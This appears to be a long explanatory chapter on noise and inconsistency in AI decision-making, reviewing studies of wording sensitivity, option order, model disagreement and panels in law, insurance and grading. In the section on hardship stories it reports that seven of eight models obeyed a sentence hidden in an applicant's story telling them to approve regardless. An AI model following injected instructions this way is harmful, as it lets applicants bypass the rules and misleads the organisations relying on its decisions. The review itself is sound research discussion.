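Experts can check rewordings in advance, but added facts need more care, because a story about hardship might also be evidence that a borrower can't repay a loan. Chun and Elkins (2026) dealt with this in *The Paradox of Robustness* by testing several versions of each case. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the model should refuse. One version adds a vivid story about danger and insecure housing. Another adds a neutral passage of similar length, about a botanical garden for example, in case longer prompts change decisions whatever they contain. A third raises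 the credit score to 700, which should change the decision. Without that version, a model that refused everybody would pass the test.

In law, people may disagree about what should count as irrelevant. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge should be open to persuasion but shouldn't decide a case on the skill of the advocates. When the better-written of two briefs wins, the result looks like noise if both make the same legal points, but not if the winning brief also contains a stronger legal argument. Suttle and Lillis therefore examine the legal content of arguments separately from their rhetorical form.

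### Subtracting the changes that repetition would cause

If a model changes 12% of its verdicts when an auditor adds an irrelevant fact, the fact may not be the cause. The model might have changed 10% of them if the auditor had sent the original prompt again.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this. They tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each allowed answer. The task was to choose the better of two answers to a question. The researchers sent each original prompt twice, and then sent versions with an irrelevant cue, such as a fake citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. They call the difference the excess:

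excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

An excess could still arise by chance, so the researchers ran a permutation test. If a cue has no effect, the altered prompt is equivalent to another repeat of the original, and it shouldn't matter which answers are labelled "original" and which "altered". The researchers shuffled these labels within each case 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled excess was at least as large as the real one. They also required a minimum size, counting a cue as biasing a model only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess was above 5 percentage points.

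The excess can understate the effect of a cue on an inconsistent model, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge, because a chance change can undo a change caused by the cue. Suppose a model grants an application with probability *p* normally and *q* with the cue. Then:

- share changed by repetition = 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- share changed by the cue = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)
- excess = (*p* − *q*)(2*p* − 1)

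If the cue lowers the chance of a grant from 90% to 60%, the excess is 24 percentage points, which is fairly close to the actual 30-point shift. But an equal drop from 50% to 20% gives an excess of zero. If the cue raises the chance from 70% to 90%, the excess is negative because the verdicts become more predictable.

Lukassen and colleagues consider the problem small for their judges, most of which were consistent. For a less consistent model, the auditor can also repeat the altered prompt and subtract the average of the two repetition rates. The result is (*p* − *q*)², which is 0.09 for both of the 30-point shifts above. Apart from sampling error, it is never negative.

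### Five legal questions, each asked 2,000 ways

The best-known test of how wording affects AI judgments in law is Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. Choi took five scenarios from an article in which the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts. He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario and found that the models' judgments were highly sensitive to phrasing. The judgments also depended on which model he used and how he extracted an answer from its output.

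Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi measured dispersion, meaning how widely the judgments were spread, and not how often the verdict changed. If the probability that a party wins varies between 0.80 and 0.95, there is plenty of dispersion but the same party always wins. They used Choi's published figures to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict would flip:

| Scenarios | Estimated share of paraphrases that flip the verdict |
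| --- | --- |
| Two scenarios | At most 1.8% and 3.0% |
| One scenario | 2% to 9% |
| Two scenarios | 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% |

This is a useful correction, but it supports Choi's conclusion about the last two scenarios, where the wording could easily decide who wins. Arbel and Hoffman point out that all five scenarios are among the most contested questions in appeal cases. That makes them unrepresentative of ordinary disputes, but judges are most likely to want help with questions like these.

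Arbel and Hoffman also argue that people vary just as much. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged the ordinary meaning of words, for example whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from Choi's data that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer. The three models had similar figures, from 19.7 points for GPT-4.1 to 24.1 for the least accurate.

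These distances don't measure sensitivity to wording, because a model could give the same answer to all 2,000 paraphrases and still be 20 points from the human average. The comparison is also with individual members of the public, whereas a court interested in ordinary meaning could survey many of them. If 100 people each typically miss the average by about 22 points, the mean of their answers would miss it by only about 2. Asking one model 100 times wouldn't reduce the error in this way if the model is off in the same direction every time.

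Arbel and Hoffman's criticism of the measurements is stronger. Choi used two methods to measure the models' confidence. For one scenario, the probabilities of the first word in the answer implied that the verdict would flip at least 28% of the time, while the other method implied 3.5% at most. Choi also didn't let the models reason before answering, although many deployed systems do reason first.

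In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates to examine whether sensitivity to wording is a real weakness of language models or largely a product of how researchers evaluate them. The practical solution for an audit is to record the decision that the deployed system actually returns.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used far more cases than Choi but fewer wordings. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a damaged GPS unit counts as a car "accessory", and asked about each scenario in nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict for every version of the question.

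The table shows, for each of the nine forms of the question, how often a model's verdict differed from the one it gave to most of the forms.

| Form of the question | Answer that means "covered" | Differed from the model's majority verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
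| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | B | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |

Some of this inconsistency comes from models that kept giving the same answer. Three of the 15 gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. A model that always answers "yes" will do so both when asked whether John is covered and when asked whether he isn't, so the same answer produces opposite verdicts.

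Requiring all nine answers to match is also a very strict test, especially because some questions contain double negatives that people find confusing too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Its verdicts on two randomly chosen forms disagree about 31% of the time. That is still a lot for a coverage decision, but it is less inconsistency than "nine out of 2,070" implies.

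The study is poor evidence about current systems, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other models were mostly small ones that Purushothama and colleagues chose because they had little training beyond the basic stages. It also has no human baseline for wording, since the 1,338 people who judged these scenarios for an earlier study answered only the plain question, not the other eight.

In a more current test, Arbel and Hoffman described disputes over 145 recently filed contracts and asked models, in separate sessions, whether one party should win and whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may have occurred even if the same question had been repeated, so the effect of naming a different party could be smaller than 15%.

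The answer format also affects judgments. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey had models rate how sexist a text was. The average rating was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 when models rated the same text with letters from A to E. Padolsey suggests that models associate high numbers with good quality, as in product reviews, and so avoid them when a high number means something bad.

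### The order of options and evidence

When a model chooses between two options, it may favour one because of its position. Padolsey tested eight models from around early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Telling them to avoid position bias didn't reliably help, and with one style of label it made them choose the second option over 5 percentage points more often.

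Newer language models are much better at this. Lukassen and colleagues found that those from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. All eight typed decision models did, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. (The dataset behind these tests always listed the better answer first, so a model that simply preferred the first answer would have looked accurate. The researchers corrected this by putting the better answer second in half of the cases.)

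The order of the criteria can also affect a model's scores. In Padolsey's tests, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity was listed last. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 out of 5 when it scored other qualities at the same time.

When an AI chooses between two options, an organisation can check whether order affects the verdict by asking in both orders and accepting the verdict only if the answers match. This doubles the number of queries. A file with ten documents has over three million possible orders, so testing a few random ones is more realistic than testing them all.

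### Typing errors and hardship stories

Applicants write differently even when the question put to the model stays the same. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested the effect of such differences by adding typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 short texts. From each text, four models had to answer a question such as which of two employees lacked stamina, choosing one employee, the other or neither. The table shows how often their answers changed at the error level the researchers consider closest to real messages.

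| Model | Release | Missing punctuation | Typing errors | All types combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The three smaller models always chose their most probable answer, so repetition should account for little of their variation. It may account for some of GPT-5.4's variation, since that model's rate is about 2% for every type of error.

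Ryu and colleagues designed the errors to leave the content intact but didn't check each text. The combined version altered nearly half of the tokens, and a badly misspelt name could make it harder to tell which employee the text referred to. Some of the changes in judgment may therefore be reasonable.

The changes also went mostly in one direction. At realistic levels of error, verdicts moved from "neither" to naming an employee up to 120 times as often as the reverse. If one group of applicants makes more typing errors, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, an effect like this would systematically bias judgments against that group or in its favour.

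Chun and Elkins tested eight models on nine scenarios in healthcare, finance and education, and found that emotional stories had almost no effect on approval rates. The difference between emotional and neutral passages was 0.003 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two percentages. That is about 0.15 percentage points from a starting approval rate of 50%. For people, they cite values of 0.3 to 0.8, or roughly 15 to 36 points from the same starting rate, but these come from other studies with different tasks, such as jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence.

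The effect remained negligible even when Chun and Elkins removed the prompt's instruction to ignore the stories. When they placed the story among the facts of the case, approvals changed by 2.3 percentage points, which was within the range expected by chance.

This result has limits. When the evidence itself changed, the models made the correct change in only 82.2% of checks, so some of their stability may come from not responding to changes of any kind. An average difference near zero could also hide individual decisions that flipped in opposite directions. Seven of the eight models followed a sentence telling them to approve the application regardless, so a model whose decisions are unaffected by a sad story may still follow an instruction hidden in it.

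### Why the results differ

Like repetition, a change in wording matters most on close calls. Suppose a rewording halves the odds of a grant. A 50% chance then falls to 33%, but a 99% chance falls only to 98%. Lukassen and colleagues found this pattern in their typed decision models, where most of the cues mainly flipped verdicts that had been close.

This explains much of the difference between Choi's results and those of Chun and Elkins. Choi used some of the hardest questions in contract law, while a credit score of 672 is clearly below 680. Chun and Elkins also tried five immigration scenarios, where the rules had exceptions and so left more room for judgment. Emotional stories had a detectable effect there, but only of 0.8 percentage points.

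The age of the models also matters. The least stable results come from models released between 2019 and 2024, and the two most stable models in Ryu and colleagues' table are also the newest. Size matters less than one might expect, since the small Gemma 4 was at least as stable as GPT-5.4.

The studies also differ in what they changed. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical typed decision model chose the better answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time after that answer had been rewritten in an emotional tone. In Chun and Elkins's study, which this result seems to contradict, the emotional passage was separate from the credit score that decided the case. Lukassen and colleagues instead put the emotion in the text that the model had to judge. Both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent. Rewriting it as an angry or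 fearful outburst may have made it worse, and if so, the model wasn't wrong to prefer the other answer.

### Meal breaks, football and photographs

Irrelevant circumstances can also affect human judges. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, who found that judges granted parole less often as a session went on, and more often again after a meal break. In a reply the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard attributed much of this pattern to the order of the cases, which wasn't random. If weaker applications tend to come up late in a session, approvals will fall even when the judges aren't hungry or tired.

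Eren and Mocan found that judges gave juveniles heavier sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. This result is harder to attribute to scheduling than the parole study's, because nobody could have arranged the court's schedule around a loss they didn't expect. Like the parole study, this is evidence of occasion noise, but it measures the effect of a single cause, not how much one judge's sentences vary from week to week overall.

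Experiments avoid the problem of case order. Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges the same appeal file but varied the defendant's identity, which was legally irrelevant. This changed the share of judges who upheld the original decision by 45 percentage points. A weak precedent, which judges are supposed to consider, had no detectable effect. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) found the opposite pattern in GPT-4o, which was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy.

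*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of people and models. In Poland, disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help from another person. The researchers wrote ten fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD, and made two versions of each. For some cases, one version described the person's difficulties at the start and the other spread them through the text. For the others, the text was the same, but the person looked distressed in one attached photograph and calm and happy in the other.

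Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists each judged one version of every case. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged both versions three times. Neither the order nor the photograph had a significant effect on the experts or the models.

But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Wodziński and colleagues say that the changes may have been too subtle. Since each expert saw only one version of a case, the results also can't show whether any of them would have decided differently on another version. We therefore can't conclude that experts and models are equally immune to irrelevant details.

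The clearest difference was between the professions. Psychologists granted support in an average of 5.35 of the ten cases and physicians in 3.67, although the two groups rated the people's functioning similarly. The legal test is whether a person can meet their "basic life needs" without help. Most psychologists included emotional and social needs, while most physicians thought mainly of physical ones, such as eating and dressing. The models mostly interpreted the phrase as the physicians did. The vague criterion had a larger measurable effect than the order of the evidence or the photograph.

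### What fixed templates and explicit criteria change

An explicit criterion reduces noise by leaving fewer borderline cases. If the Polish rules said whether communication counts as a basic need, physicians and psychologists would have one less reason to disagree, and a model's answer would depend less on the question's wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to measure how a model's scores change with the prompt. For models whose scores do change, Choi and colleagues recommend, in a presentation of the work, adding a detailed scoring guide and having the model reason step by step. Padolsey's instruction about position bias failed, which is a good reason to test such additions before relying on them.

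Criteria can also make decisions consistent in the wrong way. A rule that only physical needs count would bring physicians' and psychologists' judgments closer together, but people whose main difficulty is communication would lose support. Measuring noise can't settle whether that is acceptable, because that is a policy decision.

With a fixed template, every case gets the same question in the same format, so an applicant's result no longer depends on which member of staff typed the request. This is especially useful when applicants are competing for the same places. But the result still depends on the template's wording.

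If the hospital in the earlier triage example adopts one of the prompts permanently and tests it by repeating cases, it will find only the run-to-run noise of 2 points. But the prompt also moves each patient's score, typically by 5 points (√(3² + 4²)), from the average over all the prompts the hospital might have used. The 3 points are the prompt's overall effect, which becomes a bias. The 4 points are its effect on particular patients, which raises some scores and lowers others in the same way every time.

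This dependence becomes visible when the template changes. If a new supplier tidied up the instructions, for example, patients near the cutoff would get different decisions even though their condition was the same. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a dispute can also exploit the dependence by "prompt shopping", which means trying different wordings until the model gives the answer the party wants. Arbel and Hoffman would require anyone who presents a model's answer in court to disclose the prompt, so that the other side can try its own prompts.

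An organisation can measure the problem without changing its template by running a sample of cases through several equivalent wordings. If five wordings all lead to a grant, the choice of template probably made no difference to that applicant. If they split three to two, the template may have decided the case, and a person should review the file.

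## Differences between models and between professionals

An organisation that keeps the same prompt template for years can still see its decisions change if it or its supplier changes the model. By Kahneman's test, a difference between two models' judgments is noise if the organisation would have been equally happy with either model.

### When the choice of model is a source of noise

The clearest case is when several vendors supply models for the same function. If two hospitals in the same group buy triage software from different companies, a patient's priority depends partly on which hospital is closer, much as a defendant's sentence depends on which judge is available.

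An update has the same effect, except that one model is used after the other. Monday's patients all get the old model and Tuesday's all get the new one, so nobody sees two answers to the same case unless an auditor reruns old files. A contract can make the replacement automatic. Arbel and Hoffman propose that businesses name in their contracts the AI model that will help resolve gaps in the wording. If the contract gives no version number, they would apply the version current when the dispute arises, because courts usually treat undated references to industry rules that way. A company that tested its contract on the old model before signing could then get a different answer from the new one.

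Two models can be equally accurate and still decide many cases differently. If each gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, they might make exactly the same errors and never disagree, or make entirely separate errors and disagree on 20% of cases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax M2 on three sets of pairwise comparisons. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But their test only compares the number of verdicts an update corrected with the number it made wrong, so many verdicts could have changed in both directions without producing a significant result.

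Some changes in verdicts are improvements. When Yang and colleagues replaced the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, accuracy on one test rose from 46% to 62%, so at least 15% of the verdicts changed. An organisation can identify the changed verdicts by running both versions on the same cases.

### How much models disagree

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini also chose the better of two answers to each question. On average, a single run matched the same model's most common verdict 86% of the time. The two models' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51.

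With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval around the 76% runs from about 58% to 88%, so the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The figures also aren't quite comparable, because the 76% is based on verdicts after 50 runs have averaged out most of the randomness, whereas a user who asked each model once would see disagreement from randomness as well as from differences between the models. In three of the seven mismatches, GPT-4.1 mini called a tie where GPT-4o mini picked a winner, which is a milder disagreement than picking opposite winners.

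The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* provides better evidence because it reports both kinds of variation in the same units. Depending on the quality being scored, the standard deviation between its three models was 0.100 to 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 for ten runs of GPT-4o mini. This is the two- to four-fold difference mentioned earlier, or about 5- to 17-fold in variance. However, the repeated runs used a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, and a higher temperature would probably have narrowed the gap.

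Part of the difference was strictness. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three faithfulness scores to 90% of the outputs. It marked an answer down unless the source stated a causal link outright, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. The models also ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.68. Adjusting each model's scores for its average severity wouldn't have removed this pattern noise, and there was a lot of it.

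Agreement also depended on the task. When the models judged factual correctness, alpha was 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries, whose accuracy is more open to dispute.

### Fifteen bar-exam answers

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had professionals and models use identical materials to grade the same answers to a mock version of the Thai bar exam, which people must pass before they can become judges. Three trained examiners wrote three essay questions on company and partnership law, with reference answers. Forty-two students and legal practitioners sat the exam, and the researchers secretly added answers by eight language models, copied into the same kind of booklet.

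Each examiner graded all 50 answers to one question. For five of the participants, the other two examiners then graded the same answers without seeing any earlier scores, so 15 answers had three independent grades each. 26 models also graded these 15 answers. Every examiner and model had the question, the official grading rules, the reference answer and the candidate's answer. The examiners did not meet beforehand to agree on standards, because the researchers wanted to see how they would differ without doing so.

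Three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, reached an alpha of 0.77. The examiners reached 0.36. (One of the five participants was in fact Claude 4.6 Opus, so that model graded three of its own answers.)

Nearly all of the gap between examiners and models came from one question. On the five answers to that question, the models' alpha was 0.68 and the examiners' was −0.34, which means the examiners agreed less than they would by chance. On the ten answers to the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75.

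That question was about a company's liability to someone who had dealt with it in good faith. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the code that decides the point. The grading rules award a correct conclusion 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. They don't specify which range applies when the decisive citation is missing.

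| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of the other 12 answers | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

On the first answer, for example, all six graders noticed that the candidate had left out the section number. Examiner A thought this made the reasoning worthless, while B and C thought the candidate had explained the idea well enough without it. The rules allow either reading.

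The noise in these scores, measured in points rather than alpha, is 1.7 for the examiners and 0.8 for the three models. Leaving out the three disputed answers lowers the examiners' figure to 1.0 and barely changes the models', so those answers account for most of the models' advantage in consistency.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then looked at how all 26 models had scored the disputed answers. Twenty-two averaged at least 5 points, three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33. No model consistently reproduced A's reading, as even GPT-5.4 Nano gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the other 5.5. The researchers conclude that the models converged on the majority's reading. This slightly overstates the agreement, because only 16 of the 22 averaged within the 6 to 8 range that B and C used, and the three leading models often chose "acceptable", a category that no examiner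 chose for the first disputed answer.

Models in general were less consistent than the leading three. Across all 15 answers, the 22 models that leaned towards B and C had an alpha of 0.56. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the 22, gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5.

Organisations normally choose an essay-grading model by testing several and picking the one that agrees best with a panel of experts. This method would reinforce the majority's reading. When two examiners share one reading and A holds another, a model that graded like A would score badly and be rejected, even though A's reading is legitimate.

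### How much fifteen answers can show

The sample is very small, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues acknowledge. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the models' runs from 0.54 to 0.91. The interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.76, so it only just excludes zero. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the calculation resamples the answers as if they were unrelated, when the gap depends on one question. A different second question might have produced no gap.

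We also can't tell from the study how common A's reading is. Finding one such examiner among three is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 91% of Thai examiners. If only one examiner in twenty graded like A, a random group of 26 human examiners would include nobody like A about a quarter of the time. The models may therefore have failed to reproduce A's reading because they vary less than human examiners do, or just because A is unusual.

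The examiners graded each answer once, so their disagreement includes some occasion noise. The three leading models repeated their grading three times at temperature 0, and each was very consistent with itself (alphas from 0.88 to almost 1). Most of the disagreement between these models therefore came from differences between the models rather than variation between runs.

However, much of the three models' agreement depended on having an official solution. Without one, their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Many organisations have no official solution for the cases they decide, so they shouldn't expect agreement as high as 0.77.

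### What models consider reasonable

The law often requires people to act "reasonably" without giving a number. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, studied 25 such standards, for example how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. They put the questions to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, 20 times each, and to 500 members of the public. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The study included no professional judges, so it doesn't provide a human baseline for legal work.

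The models' answers were often very uniform. Nearly all the models gave landlords 24 hours, as if the law had set a fixed rule. Patel and colleagues report the typical distance from the median for 22 questions. The models' answers were closer together than the people's on 13 questions, further apart on five, and equally spread on four.

Immigration detention was one of the exceptions. When asked how many days the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before removal, the models gave answers that were typically 60 days from their own median, while the people's answers were typically only 8 days from theirs. Despite this wider disagreement, the models tended to allow longer detention than the people did. Their median was 90 days, compared with 10 for the people, and a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen person's 94% of the time.

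Patel and colleagues found similar leanings towards the government and companies on other questions. The models' median for a reasonable ban on working for a competitor was 12 months, compared with 6 for the people. The models' answer for the share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features was 5%, compared with 15% for the people. The researchers call these results preliminary because they hadn't designed the questions to test for such leanings. Some answers may also reflect knowledge of the law rather than sympathy for the government. US immigration law, for instance, sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order.

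### Six models and 119 contracts

When there is no correct answer, it's hard to tell whether models share an error or just an opinion. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this problem in *Generative Gap Filling* by testing models on clauses that the parties to real contracts had already agreed. They removed one important clause from each of 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US financial regulator in 2026. Six models then read the rest of each contract and a short description of a dispute, and chose which of four options the parties had agreed on. Each model answered once per contract.

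The models chose correctly 87% of the time, and each scored between 84% and 92%. Their errors overlapped heavily. All six chose correctly on 87 of the contracts. If their errors had been unrelated but equally frequent, all six would have been correct on about 53. All six were wrong on five contracts, whereas with unrelated errors they would all be wrong on about one contract in 250,000.

The error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same cases. Across the 15 pairs of models, it averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.75.

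In all five contracts that every model got wrong, the hidden clause reversed what the law or the market would normally provide, according to a model Arbel and Hoffman used to classify the clauses. One clause let a company pass on its licence to anybody without asking the licence's owner. Overall, the models were right 94% of the time about conventional clauses and 60% of the time about clauses that reversed the convention. They seem to rely on what contracts usually say, which works unless the parties have agreed to something unusual.

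Shared training can produce shared errors in people as well as in models, though Arbel and Hoffman do not report an error correlation for lawyers. In a separate experiment with three contracts, 48 lawyers and judges identified 59% of the hidden terms, compared with 88% for the models. One contract concerned glass bottles that a manufacturer had made based on a customer's forecast. Most of the lawyers who got the question about this contract wrong assumed that the customer had to pay only for signed orders, which is probably the more common arrangement. The models got that question right in 84 runs. In all 84, they then answered a follow-up question about the price incorrectly, and in 81 they chose the same wrong option.

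### One model in every case

Using one model for every case removes the variation between models but repeats that model's errors. Suppose 1,000 candidates in the Thai exam leave out the decisive citation, and a third of the examiners grade like A. About 333 candidates would get a very low score because of who graded them. If Claude 4.6 Opus graded everybody, all 1,000 would score around 6, which is fairer in that the same omission would get about the same score. But if the Bar Council later decided that A had been right, all 1,000 scores would be about 5 points too high.

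This matters a great deal when an organisation relies on a total. An insurer, for example, sets money aside based on its adjusters' estimates of what claims will cost. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by $3,000, in either direction, and the errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 claims the errors mostly cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about $95,000 ($3,000 × √1,000). A model that underestimates every claim by $300 is ten times as accurate on each one, but it leaves the insurer $300,000 short.

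Relying on a single model also hides useful disagreement. The three Thai examiners revealed a gap in the grading rules by disagreeing about it. A council that used only one model would have seen sensible-looking scores and had no reason to check. If every insurer in a market used the same model, a customer given a bad quote could no longer get a better one elsewhere.

On the other hand, an organisation that uses only one model can correct an error for everybody at once, which would be much easier than changing the habits of 208 federal judges. But the organisation has to discover the error first, and that is difficult.

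### What a panel of models buys

An organisation could instead ask several models and combine their answers. How much this helps depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose a panel has *n* equally noisy members and every pair has the same error correlation, *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms, each *r* times as large, divided by *n*². As a share of one member's variance, this simplifies to:

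*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

For the six contract models, with *r* = 0.54, the panel's variance is 0.54 + 0.46/6, or 62% of a single model's. If their errors had been independent, it would have been 1/6, or 17%. Because noise is the square root of variance, the panel has 79% of a single model's noise instead of 41%. Adding more models would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term and leave the first at 54%.

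The table shows the remaining variance for several error correlations. The correlation of 0.34 is the average for pairs of models from different families in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops. The correlation of 0.95 is typical of what Yang and colleagues found on one test when they ran the same Qwen3 model several times.

| Panel | Error correlation | 3 members | 6 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
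| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 0 | 33% | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| Different model families | 0.34 | 56% | 45% | 37% | 34% |
| Contract models | 0.54 | 69% | 62% | 56% | 54% |
| One model run repeatedly | 0.95 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The last row shows why voting over repeated runs makes a model's answers more consistent but not much more accurate. Adding models from other companies is better, though still far from ideal. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family, so adding another version or prompt from the same family helped less than adding a model from a different family.

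Some researchers invert the formula to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. The six contract models are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges, and the 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* are equivalent to about 2.6. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5, although its nine models came from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available models are equivalent to 3.5 and reports that model family, prompt style and training differences did not fully explain the shared errors.

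A panel equivalent to only two or three judges can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. But the nine-model panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, so an organisation could have saved money by using that model alone, if it knew which one was best.

The formula describes an average, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. It also leaves out any bias that all the members share. Patel and colleagues found that the models they tested leaned towards longer detention, and a panel of those models would not correct that bias, however many it included.

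Disagreement within a panel can also show which cases need a closer look. The six contract models all agreed on 89 of the 119 contracts, and they were right on 87 of those, or 98%. On the other 30, the models' individual answers were right only 57% of the time. A law firm that accepted the unanimous answers could have a lawyer read just the remaining quarter of the contracts, but it would still accept two wrong answers, both about clauses that reversed the usual terms. Arbel and Hoffman also recommend closer scrutiny when models disagree, and warn that even a unanimous answer shouldn't settle the matter when a contract's terms are unconventional.

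## Whether human inconsistency is the right benchmark

Suppose an organisation audits its staff and a model on the same files and finds that the model is more consistent. Some people would say this is enough, because a system need only be more consistent than the people it replaces. Others would demand more, because greater consistency is achievable and a model's errors affect everyone it assesses. Still others think consistency is the wrong goal for work such as judging, where they want people to use discretion.

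### Beating the people it replaces

The argument for requiring AI only to match human consistency is that somebody has to decide each case anyway. If a hospital rejects a model whose decisions flip in 5% of cases and keeps clinicians who disagree in 20%, more patients get a decision that depends on chance.

In law, models are often more consistent than human professionals. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and found that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) collected about 50,000 decisions from three models, laypeople and legal professionals, and also found far less noise in the models' decisions.

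The sentencing study also suggests that models can be more accurate than judges. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers infer from this that the models are closer to any plausible right answer.

A model can be more consistent than human judges and close to their average, yet less accurate than they are. Suppose judges' sentences for a crime average 8 years, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and a model always gives 9. If the right sentence is 8 years, the model is much more accurate. If it is 3 years, the judges' mean squared error is 5² + 3², or 34, and the model's is 6², or 36. The model is more accurate only if the right sentence is above 4 years. The judges' average may well not be that far off, but comparing the model with that average can't rule it out.

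A model can also be more consistent than people and still share their biases. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They varied less than human jurors but showed the same psychological biases.

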